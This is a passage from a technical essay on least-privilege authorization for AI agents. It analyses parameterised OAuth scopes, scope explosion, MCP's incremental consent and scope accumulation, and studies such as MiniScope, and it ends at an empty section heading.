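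PAuth allows values to be supplied while the agent is working, but the sequence of calls must be clear when the user signs. Its designers acknowledge that this favours agents that plan a whole task before acting, because splitting the task into small steps gives the user more intermediate values to confirm. An agent that must read an email to learn its task cannot plan the task before reading it.

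*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) points out that task-scoped checks decide whether an agent may perform an existing action, but a permitted call can return a new resource or identity with its own authority. For example, if an agent is allowed to create a shared folder, something still has to determine what it may do with the folder afterwards.

### Scopes that carry parameters

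OAuth does not limit scopes to operators. RFC 6750's television example includes a channel and a set of ratings. A bank could likewise define a scope that means "transfer up to $150 to my Citi account", or put the same details in a Rich Authorization Request, an OAuth extension that carries them as structured data. All this machinery may therefore seem unnecessary, and the fault may seem to lie with services that wrote crude scopes and could write better ones.

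FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard from the health-data organisation HL7 that sorts health records into types such as Observation, Condition and Immunization. SMART on FHIR adds rules for giving applications access to those records through OAuth. In the first version of SMART on FHIR, a scope named a type of record and an action, as in `patient/Observation.read`. An application that needed only laboratory results had to ask for all observations, including vital signs and answers to questions about the patient's social history.

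The draft of version 2 of HL7's *SMART App Launch* lets an application add search conditions to a scope. For example, `patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory` permits the application to read (`r`) and search (`s`) only laboratory observations. The service no longer has to define every scope in advance. It defines a grammar, and the application uses it to write the scope it needs.

This is a counterexample to the claim that scopes can name only an operator, and it has official backing. *Standardized API for patient and population services* (2024), a guide to the US certification rules for health software, gave developers until December 31, 2025 to support version 2.0.0. Another draft, *SMART Permission Tickets*, uses such scopes as a ceiling. The server grants only what falls within both the ceiling and the application's request, and the scope itself contains the limit.

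SMART can also set the target without writing it into the scope. `patient/Observation.rs` refers to a single patient but does not identify them. When a doctor opens an application from a patient's record, the server returns that patient's identifier with the access token, and the token works only for that patient. The same scope can therefore give access to different patients' records at different times. A mail service could similarly tie a token to whichever message the user has open.

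In practice, services use much less than the full grammar. The draft requires support only for the `category` condition. It classes several more powerful conditions as experimental, including a filter for any code on a list of diabetes codes, because servers may have trouble supporting them consistently and fast enough. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets the detailed American requirements, makes eight category-based scopes mandatory, three for Condition records and five for Observation records. Oracle Health has announced support for the same two record types, with `category` as the only condition.

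A scope limited to one category can still cover more than a task needs. The laboratory scope covers every laboratory result the patient has ever had, while a question about last week's cholesterol test needs only one. Access also depends on how results are labeled, so an application that holds the scope for either of two categories can read a result filed under both. Write scopes are even less specific. In the draft's example, an application that needs to add a blood-pressure reading asks for `patient/Observation.c`, which HL7 notes also allows it to add other kinds of observation. The scope doesn't limit the value of the reading either, so an agent that typed 210 instead of 120 would pass the check.

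These limits reflect what health services have chosen to require, and a bank could choose differently. Recipients and maximum amounts are simple to compare, and a server can check them faster than a list of diabetes codes. The question is which parts of a task a parameter could hold even in a well-designed scheme.

| Part of the task | Ordinary scope | Scope with parameters | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
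| Make a transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay my Citi account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay a quarter of the balance | No | Only as a maximum | Exactly, once Citi has reported |
| Pay only if the balance is over $1,000 | No | No | Yes |
| Refund whoever just sent me 10.00 | No | Amount only | Yes, if the rule picks the right payment |
| Do what this email asks | No | No | Asks the user |

For the Citi payment, the parameterised scope does nearly everything that matters. Suppose the user names the Citi account as the recipient and sets a limit of $150. The agent could then pay $150 when it should have paid $100, and the extra $50 would sit in the user's own account with Citi. A thief would gain nothing from that. The designers' most vivid example shows that no fixed scope can express the exact amount, but a fixed recipient and a sensible maximum would prevent almost all of the harm. (The limit would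 have to apply to the total, since otherwise the agent could make the same payment twice.)

The argument is stronger when the agent learns the recipient or target only during the task. To refund the friend, a user who could set parameters could fix the amount at 10.00 but would have to leave the recipient open. In the plumber task, the address is in a message that nobody has opened when the user gives the instruction, so a scope approved at that point must allow a reply to at least anyone in the mailbox, if not anyone at all. The user can't set a maximum, as they could for an amount, because an address is either right or wrong. The user could approve a narrower scope once the agent has found the message, but would then be setting the permission after the work began.

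The second premise therefore holds for the scopes that Google and many other services offer today. PAuth makes the stronger claim that no refinement of scopes can close the gap. That claim is right about computed amounts, but it matters most for recipients and targets that the agent has not yet found.

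## Scope explosion when permissions are made finer

The third premise is that replacing overly broad scopes with narrower ones would soon produce too many scopes, a problem that engineers call scope explosion. OAuth does allow narrower scopes, as SMART on FHIR shows.

### Counting the combinations

A mail service with four actions (read, create, change and delete) and six types of resource (messages, drafts, attachments, labels, filters and settings) would need 24 scopes to cover each pair separately, compared with Gmail's 14. The scopes would also need limits to fit a task such as the plumber's, and each limit would multiply the number of scopes.

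| What each scope specifies | Options | Scopes in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Action and resource type | 4 × 6 | 24 |
| Also the age of the item | 4 | 96 |
| Also the correspondent (anyone, saved contacts, own company) | 3 | 288 |
| Also the number of items (1, 10, unlimited) | 3 | 864 |
| The same, but with 500 named correspondents instead of three groups | 500 | 144,000 |

These are upper bounds because some combinations, such as settings from a particular correspondent, make no sense. In the last row, every user would also have a different catalogue, which would change whenever a stranger wrote to them, so the service could no longer publish it in advance.

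The total grows this way only if the service defines a separate string for every combination. A service with a grammar like SMART's defines the parts and lets developers combine them, so 20 terms (4 + 6 + 4 + 3 + 3) would express all 864 scopes in the example. The catalogue stays small, but a developer still has to find the right combination, the user has to understand it and the server has to enforce it. HL7's draft requires servers to support only a small part of the SMART grammar, so enforcement alone probably takes considerable work.

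### One issue, nine scopes

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, has tried finer scopes and partly retreated from them. Its *Jira scopes for OAuth 2.0 (3LO) and Forge apps*, last updated in November 2024, lists six "classic" scopes and more than 170 "granular" ones. The classic `write:jira-work` permits creating, editing and deleting issues, Jira's term for tasks and bug reports. The granular list separates writing from deleting, so a developer can let an agent file an issue without letting it delete any. Atlassian still recommends the classic scopes wherever they are available and advises developers to use fewer than 50 scopes per application.

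According to a respondent in SahilAnower's forum thread *Jira cloud rest api integration through Oauth-2-3LO*, an application that reads a single issue needs either the classic `read:jira-work` scope or nine granular scopes, including ones for avatars, votes, security levels and field configurations. Because the consent screen shows a title and description for each scope, the user would see nine entries instead of one. The nine scopes nevertheless grant less access, because the classic scope also includes attachments and work logs, which have their own granular scopes. A user who judged the request by its length would wrongly conclude that the granular version grants more.

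The descriptions don't help much either. The scope titled "View issue meta" just repeats its title as its description, and another entry reads "View issue field valueses". Writing clear text for 170 permissions evidently takes a lot of work.

Changing an existing catalogue of scopes is harder still. Atlassian announced the new scopes in February 2022 and gave developers until August 23 to move to them. It dropped that requirement in *Pausing the rollout of new scopes for Forge and OAuth 2.0 (3LO) apps* after learning that the switch had harmed some customers. According to Atlassian's *App Access to Data*, developers later asked for a clear mapping from old scopes to new ones and enough warning when customers might have to consent again. By then the company was considering a compromise, with broad scopes for harmless data such as project avatars and narrow ones for sensitive actions such as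 deletion.

In another forum thread, *Atlassian recommends "classic" permission scopes, why?*, a contributor adds that any new scope forces a major update, which each customer's administrators must install by hand. This gives developers a reason to request a broad scope at the start, in case they need it later.

Part of Atlassian's trouble came from a badly handled migration, and a smaller step can work better. Asana, which makes similar software, used to give every application full access to the user's account. Asana's *OAuth permission scopes* introduced 14 scopes, such as `tasks:read`, and Asana expected large companies to adopt more applications as a result. Going from one scope to 14 removes a lot of excess access and leaves a list that a person can read in a minute. Connect2id's *How to define and manage OAuth 2.0 scopes*, documentation for an authorization server, likewise recommends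 fine-grained scopes but warns against making them "so granular that they become unmanageable", without specifying a number.

### Whether the token runs out of room

Another common objection is that an access token cannot hold fine-grained permissions. Sandoval (2026), in *What Is Scope Sprawl?*, calls it technically impossible to put every combination of resource and operation into a token, because HTTP limits the size of headers. Oso, which sells a rival way of managing permissions, makes a similar point about permissions for individual documents in *OAuth Isn’t Enough for Agents*.

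The arithmetic only partly supports them. In the Jira example, the nine granular scopes take up 193 characters, or about 21 each, compared with 14 for the single classic scope. At that rate, 50 scopes need about 1,100 characters, which fits easily within the 8,000 or so that many web servers accept by default. All 864 scopes from the invented mail service would need more than 18,000. But a token only has to list the scopes the user granted, and nobody would grant all 864 for one task.

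The same goes for individual messages. If each message identifier has 16 characters, listing the ten messages in the plumber task takes about 170 characters, while listing a mailbox of 20,000 takes 340,000. Size therefore rules out listing every item in a broad grant, but not in a narrow one. OAuth also allows a token to be a short reference to permissions stored on the server, which removes the size limit. The burden on users, developers and administrators is a more serious problem than token size.

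### When a task has two smallest grants

Microsoft and Google publish two of the largest catalogues. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which applications reach mail, files, calendars and chats in Microsoft 365, has 919 named permissions. Google's catalogue covers 517 application programming interfaces (APIs), each a set of requests that programs can make to a service. These APIs contain the 23,852 methods mentioned earlier, of which 23,603 require a scope. Of those, 46.0% accept any one of several scopes (73 in one case), and Google leaves the choice to the developer.

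A developer who wants the least authority must therefore compare the alternatives, and Xu set out to measure how often that comparison has a single right answer. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the whole task. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint strictly inside its own. A task can have more than one minimal grant. Suppose the task is to read file 1, and two scopes cover it. One permits reading and changing file 1, and the other permits reading files 1 and 2. Each allows something the other does not, so neither footprint lies inside the other. Xu calls such grants incomparable.

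Google's data-analysis service BigQuery provides a real case. Two scopes are minimal and sufficient for reading a project's metadata:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Methods allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Methods that change something | 144 | 61 |

A developer who fears leaks would choose `bigquery`, while one who fears damage would choose the read-only scope. (A read-only scope should allow no changes at all. Xu identified changes mainly from the type of HTTP request, so some of the 61 are probably reads that the method misclassified.)

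Xu found every minimal grant for a task by listing the scopes that allow each operation, finding all combinations that include at least one scope from every list, and discarding any whose footprint strictly contained another's. The calculation uses only the companies' own tables and no language model. The table below gives the share of tasks with two or more incomparable minimal grants.

| Catalogue and type of task | Tasks | No single smallest grant |
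|---|---|---|
| Graph, acting for a user's work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application acting without a user | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, acting for a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods of one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, two, three or five random methods from one API | 8,340 for each number | 3.4–4.0% |

The choice between minimal grants can greatly change how many operations are allowed. For editing a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, one minimal grant allows 6 operations and another allows 265. For managing projects in Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, one allows 248 and another allows 12,247. These are extreme cases, but when each distinct set of competing grants is counted once, the widest grant still typically allowed 2.0 times as many operations as the narrowest on Google and 3.6 times as many on Microsoft Graph for work accounts.

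Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels are often too coarse to help choose between permissions. In the two modes with enough data, 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs, in which neither grant contains the other, have the same level. For listing and creating OAuth permission grants, the choice is between a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular requests) and one that reaches 11, and both are at level 4. Even when one grant contains the other, the two have the same level in about 61% of pairs.

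Google publishes no such level. Xu applied a five-step scale modelled on the one in the *FORTIS* benchmark, and more than 90% of Google's incomparable pairs received equal ratings. The simplest version of that scale, based only on the type of HTTP request, gave almost the same result on both catalogues. The scale therefore explains most of the difference between the two companies' figures.

More detailed measures can rank the same grants differently. For each grant, Xu counted the operations it allowed, the operations that change something and the services it reached, and recorded whether it included any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the incomparable pairs on Google, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. The figures for the two main Graph modes were 23.4% and 15.7%. For these pairs, the usual advice to developers to "use the narrowest scope" is therefore incomplete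 until someone decides which risk matters more.

All these rates depend on how Xu constructed the tasks. There is no public record of what deployed agents do with these permissions, so Xu generated tasks from the structure of the tables. A typical Google task consisted of every method for one resource, and a Graph task grouped endpoints with similar addresses. Real agents may choose very different combinations, so the 30% and 3% are not estimates of how often they face an ambiguous choice. Some of the tenfold gap could also come from Xu grouping the two companies' operations differently.

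### How models choose between minimal grants

Xu also had six frontier models from different companies choose among these grants. In the first test, every option was minimal, and the models made 1,176 choices. When they saw only the permission names, as an agent requesting a scope normally would, they picked the narrowest grant, the one allowing the fewest operations, 54.6% of the time and the broadest 20.6% of the time. Telling them how many operations each grant allowed raised the share of narrowest choices to 79.9%. With that information, three models chose the narrowest grant almost every time, and the other three did so 53.1% to 76.5% of the time.

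In the second test, which mixed minimal grants with larger ones, the models almost always picked a minimal grant when asked to, but they picked the grant with the fewest operations in only 74.1% of the choices. In 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. These choices are hard to justify as a different view of risk, because no weighting of the four measures would favour them.

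The models only had to choose from a list of grants that would all work. An agent composing its own request could also name a scope that doesn't exist or ask for too little, and this test could not detect either error. Showing the number of operations next to each permission name helped considerably, which suggests an easy improvement for consent screens and developer consoles.

### Why Google's catalogue gives clearer answers

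Google's figures show, however, that a large catalogue need not be confusing. Its tables have a single smallest grant for 96.8% of the resource tasks. Xu attributes this to scopes that are finer within each service and often nested, so that a narrow scope lies inside a broader one. The nesting also makes it safer to add permissions gradually. In 23,448 invented workflows of two to eight steps, a program that took the narrowest grant at each step ended with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

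A single smallest grant may still be far too large. A service with one scope for everything would have a unique smallest grant for every task, but that grant would be too broad for almost all of them. Xu found an example of this in 1,500 tasks from a public collection of other companies' API descriptions. None of the tasks had competing minimal grants, because the descriptions mostly cover how a program should identify itself and include little about what it may do. Google's low rate of ties therefore shows only that developers usually have a clear choice. The Gmail example suggests that the scope they choose is often broader than the task needs.

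Removing the ties would also take relatively few new permissions. Whenever two grants tie for a task, the company could add a permission that covers only what they have in common. The 147 ambiguous Graph tasks for work accounts come from 51 distinct sets of tied grants, so 51 new permissions, about 6% of the existing 919, would resolve them. On Google, 24 would resolve the 90 ambiguous resource tasks. The true number would be somewhat higher, because a new permission could create new ties in other tasks. Some of the new permissions would also have to span products that the company manages separately.

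These additions would still only distinguish kinds of operation. The number of scopes in the invented mail service exploded because of ages, correspondents and numbers of items, none of which appear in Xu's tables. A company can therefore refine its list of methods with moderate effort, but listing every limit on the arguments would take far more, even without counting values that the agent learns only while it works.

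### Broad requests in a fine-grained system

Even a good catalogue of permissions reduces access only if developers choose the narrow ones. In *Lost in Permissions*, Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026) examined the permissions that third-party applications request from Microsoft 365. These are business applications of all kinds, and agents are at most a small part of them.

Microsoft's marketplace listed 8,232 add-ins in September 2025, but no single source gave both a description and a list of permissions for each one. The researchers therefore combined data from the stores with two other sources. One was a script they wrote to install applications in a test organisation and record the permissions each received, though it could install only 432. The other was a list of 285 applications from their own university, whose system serves more than 35,000 users. After removing duplicates, uncertain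 matches and unusable descriptions, the researchers had 1,069 applications with both a description and a list of permissions.

Longo and colleagues regard this low number as evidence of poor transparency. Their example of the Wikipedia application supports this view, because only one of its three installation routes, the one through Teams, shows the user any information about permissions. But the number is not a disclosure rate, because the script also failed when consent pages broke or an application required separate registration, and the researchers did not use applications that requested no permissions.

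The applications each requested between 1 and 32 permissions, drawn from more than 300. To find unusual requests, the researchers sorted the applications into 24 topics by their descriptions and ran three anomaly-detection algorithms within each topic. All three algorithms flagged the same 139 applications, or 13%. A flag means only that the permissions are unusual for the topic. Some of the flagged applications requested less than their peers, and others were flagged because they used permissions limited to a single team or chat, which were rare.

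The researchers then inspected eight flagged applications by hand. Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could change events in every calendar in the organisation. Officely, a desk-booking tool, could delete any chat message. The project-management application monday.com could change how every user signs in. Longo and colleagues say six of the eight have permissions that seem excessive or hard to justify, but their descriptions clearly support this for only four. Of the other four, one requested too little access, two used narrow permissions appropriately, and one had broad access that the researchers considered justified by its purpose.

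A fine-grained catalogue does not guarantee narrow requests. The mind-mapping application Mindomo 9.0 asks for `Files.ReadWrite.All`, which Longo and colleagues describe as reaching every file in the organisation. Another application in the sample uses Microsoft's `Files.ReadWrite`, which lacks that organisation-wide reach. The study has no coarse system for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse the requests would be with fewer permissions to choose from. It also examined only what the applications requested, not what they did with the access.

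### Where the 18.5% figure comes from

Papers on agent security sometimes cite 18.5% as evidence that OAuth applications request too much access. The figure comes from Dimova, Van Goethem and Joosen's *Everybody’s Looking for SSOmething* (2023). In October 2021, they visited 100,000 popular websites with an automated browser and found 6,211 that let users log in through OAuth with an account from a provider such as Google or Facebook. Of these, 1,151 (18.53%) requested at least one "non-minimal" scope.

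In this study, a request is "non-minimal" if it asks for more than the least information the login provider offers. A dating site's request for the user's age is non-minimal even if the site needs the age. To find out how much of the extra access was necessary, Dimova and colleagues took 100 of these websites and reduced each request to the minimum. Login worked as before on 65 of them. Another 24 asked the user for the missing information after login, and 8 of those asked for it even when they had received every scope they requested. On the remaining 11, login failed or gave an error message.

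If those 100 sites are representative, about 12% of websites with OAuth login (65% of 18.53%) requested something the login did not need. This estimate is also uncertain because the researchers checked only the first page after login, and a site might have used the data later.

Later papers changed the claim. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) says that 18.5% of OAuth deployments request "unnecessary scopes", which treats every scope above the minimum as unneeded. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), by the same three researchers, claims that broad tokens increase the probability of privilege escalation and data leakage by about 18.5%. Dimova and colleagues did not measure that probability. Their figure describes what login buttons requested in 2021 and is not direct evidence about agents.

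The original study has more useful evidence on whether finer scopes help, because it compares login providers.

| Provider | Scopes offered | Websites using it | Requested more than the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 3 | 654 | 75.1% |
| Apple | 3 | 604 | 0% |
| Facebook | 16 | 4,743 | 8.0% |
| Microsoft | 23 | 35 | 82.9% |
| Google | 269 | 3,400 | 3.1% |

The number of scopes a provider offers evidently explains little unless we also know whether one of them suits the common purpose, which here is to identify the user. The comparison between Twitter and Google strongly favors finer scopes. Twitter's narrowest scope already let a website read the user's tweets, lists and account settings, and three quarters of the websites asked for permission to write as well. But Apple had as few scopes as Twitter and no excess requests, while Microsoft had many more scopes and did worst, though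 on only 35 websites. The minimum permission also varies between providers. Google and Facebook also review applications that want more than the minimum, which may deter developers as much as the available scopes do.

### Filters instead of more scopes

Requests look much less restrained when applications need access for more than login. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) examined 62 applications from Google's marketplace for workplace software and judged that 50 requested more access than they needed. They inferred each application's needs from its description because they could not see the code. Those needs varied widely, from receipts attached to emails for Wellybox to travel bookings for TripIt. The researchers doubt that service providers could implement a separate scope for every such purpose, or that developers could learn them all.

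The proposed alternative is a program on the user's own device that holds the broad Google permission and passes on only filtered data. Developers build the filter from a small set of operations, much as the grammar in the mail example builds 864 scopes from 20 terms, and Google does not have to change anything. In a test, 18 students acting as developers finished programming tasks in an average of 9.1 minutes with this approach, compared with 18.0 minutes using the ordinary interfaces.

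The system also casts doubt on the idea that finer permissions must overwhelm users. In a separate study with 100 participants, people were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse the narrower requests. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes a related option on Google's consent screen, where a user can share a calendar with an application but refuse it access to email. People may accept a request without understanding it, but a narrow request can be easier to accept than a broad one. The nine Jira entries are hard to read because they divide one simple purpose into technical parts. A narrower request can still be short and plain, such as "receipts attached to your emails" instead of "all your email."

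OAuthHub still requires the developer to declare the filter before the application requests access. This works for Wellybox, which needs receipts every month, but not for a general assistant that might need receipts one day and a message from a plumber the next.

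## Choosing scopes before the agent knows what it will do

The developer of a receipt sorter can declare a filter in advance because the program does the same job every month. The fourth premise concerns clients whose job changes with each request. OAuth requires consent before the first successful call to a service, but an agent works out much of its plan after it has started reading. The client therefore has to name permissions for operations it can't yet list. The premise is that it must either request too much at the start or keep interrupting the user later.

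Suppose the user extends the plumber task: "If I'm free on Tuesday, accept the plumber's offer, put the visit in my calendar and file the quote." The client can infer from this that it needs access to a mailbox, a calendar and a file store, but not that the quote might be a link to another company's website or that the plumber might want a deposit. It must either request scopes for such possibilities in advance, though most runs of the task will never use them, or interrupt the task to ask the user for more access, when the user may be asleep.

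*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compared products that handled this in different ways. Users who connected Gmail to ChatGPT or Claude approved a fixed set of permissions once, and later calls ran without further approval. With a custom MCP server, Claude asked the user to approve every call and showed its arguments. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk actions without asking but requested approval for risky ones, such as network access. These prompts come from the application and don't change the OAuth grant. To change the grant, the client has to send the user back to the authorization server.

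### How an MCP client picks its scopes

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification lets a client start with few scopes and request more when the server refuses a call. The procedure goes like this:

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server rejects the call with status 401 and should name the scopes the client needs, for example `files:read`.
2. If the server names scopes, the client should request those. If it doesn't, the client should request every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server publishes about itself. If there is no list either, the client leaves the scope field out of its request.
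3. When a later call needs more than the token allows, the server should answer with status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the minimum scopes for that operation.
4. The client adds these scopes to the ones it requested before, sends the user to the consent page with the combined set, and retries the call with the new token. After a few failures it gives up.

The fallback in step 2 seems at odds with the specification's own recommendation of least privilege. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a guide for developers, defends the fallback by arguing that MCP clients are general-purpose programs that typically don't know enough about a particular service to choose among its scopes. By requesting all of them, the client leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user.

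But the user may know no more than the client about what `files:admin` covers, and many consent screens only let the user accept or reject the whole list. The fallback works as intended only if the list is short. Under the specification, `scopes_supported` is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, but a developer going by the field's name could easily list every scope the server supports. A client that follows the rules would then request them all.

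Servers have more freedom in step 3, where they may choose scopes based on the call's arguments. A mail server could request one scope when the agent writes to a saved contact and another when it writes to a stranger. This partly provides the recipient limits that `gmail.send` lacks, but once the user has approved writing to strangers, the token covers every stranger.

### A session in five steps

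Step 4 makes a client's grant grow with each new request. Engineers call this scope accumulation. The table shows it for the longer plumber task on an invented office server. The server specifies the minimum scopes needed each time, none of its scopes includes another, and the user approves every request.

| Step | Scope it needs | Scopes the client requests | Scopes this step doesn't use |
|---|---|---|---|
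| Open the plumber's message | `mail:read` | 1 | 0 |
| Check whether Tuesday is free | `calendar:read` | 2 | 1 |
| Send the acceptance | `mail:send` | 3 | 2 |
| Add the visit to the calendar | `calendar:write` | 4 | 3 |
| File the quote | `files:write` | 5 | 4 |

After each refusal, the client requests all the scopes it requested before plus those the server has just named, so the request never shrinks. If the client starts with no scopes and adds one at a time, and the consent page lists the whole request each time, the user reads fifteen entries (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) to approve five scopes.

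The next morning the user asks the same agent to summarise a newsletter. This needs only `mail:read`, but a client that still has its token can also send mail, change the calendar and write files without the user seeing a consent page. Chen and colleagues describe this as "silent execution within a valid grant". An action inside an existing grant triggers no new approval, even if it is irreversible and nobody specifically approved it. Requesting scopes step by step protects the user best on the first day, when the grant is small. After a few weeks of varied tasks, the client has roughly the same access as if it had requested everything at the start.

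Requesting the union of old and new scopes keeps the client from losing access it already has. Suppose the client requested only `calendar:read` at the second step and received a token with that scope alone. If the agent then reopened the plumber's message to check the time, the server would refuse because the token lacked `mail:read`. The client would fetch a token for mail, lose access to the calendar, and send the user to the consent page at every switch between the two. Servers don't prevent this loop, because they only have to list the scopes needed for the call they refuse. The Model Context Protocol's guide adds that with the union, servers don't have to track which scopes each client already holds.

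A client could also avoid the loop by keeping both tokens and choosing one for each call. No single token would gain scopes, but the user's approvals would still add up. The client would need information about which token suits which tool, and so far that information comes mostly from refused calls.

The specification is also inconsistent about what goes into the union. One passage refers to scopes the user granted, but the procedure uses the scopes the client *requested*. If a user refuses `files:write` and approves the rest, a client that follows the procedure literally will ask for `files:write` again on the next consent page. The guide advises clients to remember recent refusals, which should help, but does not specify for how long. A draft of the next Model Context Protocol specification contained the same rules in October 2026.

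### MCP's advice on keeping scopes few

The guide treats broad grants as a security problem. In its example, an attacker finds an access token in a log. The token carries `files:*`, `db:*` and `admin:*` because the server listed every scope in `scopes_supported` and the client requested them all. The attacker can immediately use dangerous tools. The owner can't revoke the token without disrupting every workflow that uses it, and can learn little from the logs about what any call was for, since one scope covered everything. The client and server could both have followed the procedure above, except that the server published a longer list than the specification intends.

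As a remedy, the Model Context Protocol suggests starting with a small scope, such as `mcp:tools-basic`, that permits only low-risk discovery and reading. When a server later refuses a request, it should name the exact scopes to add. The guide gives servers three options for which scopes to name, and the choice affects how often the user sees a consent page. The table applies these options to the five-step session, assuming that the office server has twelve scopes and correctly guesses the whole task when it tries to anticipate later steps.

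| What the server names | Consent pages | Average scopes held per step |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the call needs | 5 | 3.0 |
| Also related scopes (reading with sending, reading a calendar with writing to it) | 3 | 3.8 |
| Also scopes it expects the client to need soon | 1 | 5.0 |
| Nothing, so that the client requests the full list | 1 | 12.0 |

The guide recommends naming related scopes, which in this session avoids two interruptions and adds less than one scope on average. That tradeoff is sensible for ordinary software but less attractive for an agent, because reading mail and sending mail are closely related, yet they are the two permissions one would most want to keep separate while the agent reads messages from strangers.

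The first three options all end with the same five scopes. They differ in how quickly the grant grows, and the procedure has no step for giving scopes back. The guide asks servers to accept tokens with reduced scopes, so a careful client could begin each task with a smaller request, but neither document requires clients to do so. Revoking a token that has accumulated scopes also stops everything the client does with it, which is the same drawback the guide identifies in broad tokens.

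### Calculating the smallest grant for a plan

MCP clients learn which scopes they need when a server refuses their requests. MiniScope, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, and IBM Research, instead calculates the scopes from the agent's planned tool calls before the agent makes them. It sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's real credentials without sharing them with the agent. When the agent submits its planned calls, MiniScope works out the smallest addition to the agent's permissions, asks the user to approve it, and checks each call as it passes through.

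The calculation depends on which scopes are broader than others. Zhu and colleagues work this out from the services' public documentation, which lists the methods each scope permits. A scope is broader than another, and sits above it in a hierarchy, if it permits every method the other does. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods accept scopes from more than one branch of the hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best overall result.

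MiniScope therefore treats the choice as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. The variable *x*ᵥ is 1 if the grant includes scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of methods that scope permits. The program minimises the sum of cost(*v*) × *x*ᵥ, while requiring every call in the plan to be permitted by at least one chosen scope.

Suppose a plan has two calls. Scope P permits the first call and three other methods, Q permits the second call and four others, and R permits both calls and five others. P and Q are the narrowest scopes for their respective calls, but their method counts add up to 4 + 5 = 9. R permits 7 methods, so the program chooses R. This is right if P and Q have no methods in common. If they share three, P and Q together permit only six different methods, one fewer than R, but the program still chooses R because it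 counts the shared methods twice. Zhu and colleagues note that developers can replace the method count with another measure.

Counting methods can also produce a misleading ranking. The name of the Calendar scope `events.readonly` suggests that it is broader than `events.public.readonly`, which applies only to public events. But MiniScope ranks the public scope higher because it permits more methods. For a task that concerns only public events, MiniScope would therefore rank access to all the user's events as the smaller grant. The plumber's mailbox raised the same problem, since a modest number of methods gave access to a large number of messages.

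When a plan changes, MiniScope keeps its existing permissions and calculates the least additional access it needs. Permissions therefore accumulate during a session, much as they do under MCP. For each new permission, the user can choose "Allow once", "Allow this session", "Always allow" or "Don't allow". Unlike MCP, MiniScope discards all but the permanent permissions when the session closes. It can do this because it enforces the limit with its own check, though the credential behind that check may still be broad.

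### Letting the model choose instead

A language model could also read the documentation and pick the scopes itself. To compare the two methods, Zhu and colleagues used the real interfaces of ten applications: Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Outlook mail, Outlook calendar, Slack, Dropbox, Notion and Zoom. Each interface has between 32 and 247 methods. No public collection of real requests to agents was suitable, so they had a language model write the requests. Some needed one call, others needed several calls in one application, and the hardest spanned three applications. They then gave five models each plan and the full table of methods and scopes, and told them to choose the least privilege.

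The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases and the open-weight models in 20% to 34%. Where each method accepts only one scope, as in Dropbox, the best models made few or no mistakes on single calls. In Calendar, Drive and Gmail, which have deep scope hierarchies, the mismatch rate could exceed 40% even for one call. Some errors gave the agent too little access rather than too much. In Outlook, for example, `Mail.ReadWrite` looks as if it includes `Mail.Read`, but in the documented permissions it doesn't.

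The models look better when judged by the size of their errors than by these rates. GPT-5's grants permitted on average 3% to 4% more methods than MiniScope's for a single application and 12% more across several. A typical grant has about 30 methods, so 12% is three or four extra. Qwen3-30B did much worse, permitting 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope on the hardest tasks. MiniScope's own measure for comparing grants also defined the correct answer, so a model would have counted as wrong if it preferred a read-only grant with more methods to a smaller one that allowed changes. Xu's catalogue study found that neither of two such grants has to be smaller in every respect.

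The models in this comparison are now more than a year old, and the newer models Xu tested almost always picked a minimal grant from a list when asked to. Accuracy is probably no longer the best reason to calculate scopes rather than have a model choose them, and speed may be a better one. On tasks across several applications, the whole run took 5.2 seconds with MiniScope, 4.9 seconds with no permission check and 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. GPT-5 also had to read about 50,000 extra tokens, which cost about $0.063 per request.

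### Six connectors that requested too much

Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to connectors, the ready-made links from ChatGPT and Claude to other services. For each connector, they computed the smallest grant that would cover all the tools it offered and compared it with what the connector requested. The figures are numbers of methods.

| Connector | ChatGPT requested | ChatGPT's tools needed | Claude requested | Claude's tools needed |
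|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | Not compared | Not compared |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their tools could use. ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors had only read tools, yet their permissions allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Claude's Google Drive connector also had only read tools, but it had an optional scope for modifying and deleting files. (The paper's table calls the third row "Google Storage", but its text describes Google Drive.)

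The timing problem cannot explain this excess, because each company knew its own list of tools when it wrote the request, and the calculation needed nothing else. These connectors could have requested less without any new protocol, so the six cases are evidence of careless or cautious developers and provide little evidence about open-ended tasks. Even a better request, however, would still allow more than a single task needs. The Gmail tools in both products needed 32 methods between them, while a single task might use two or three.

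### How often the user has to answer

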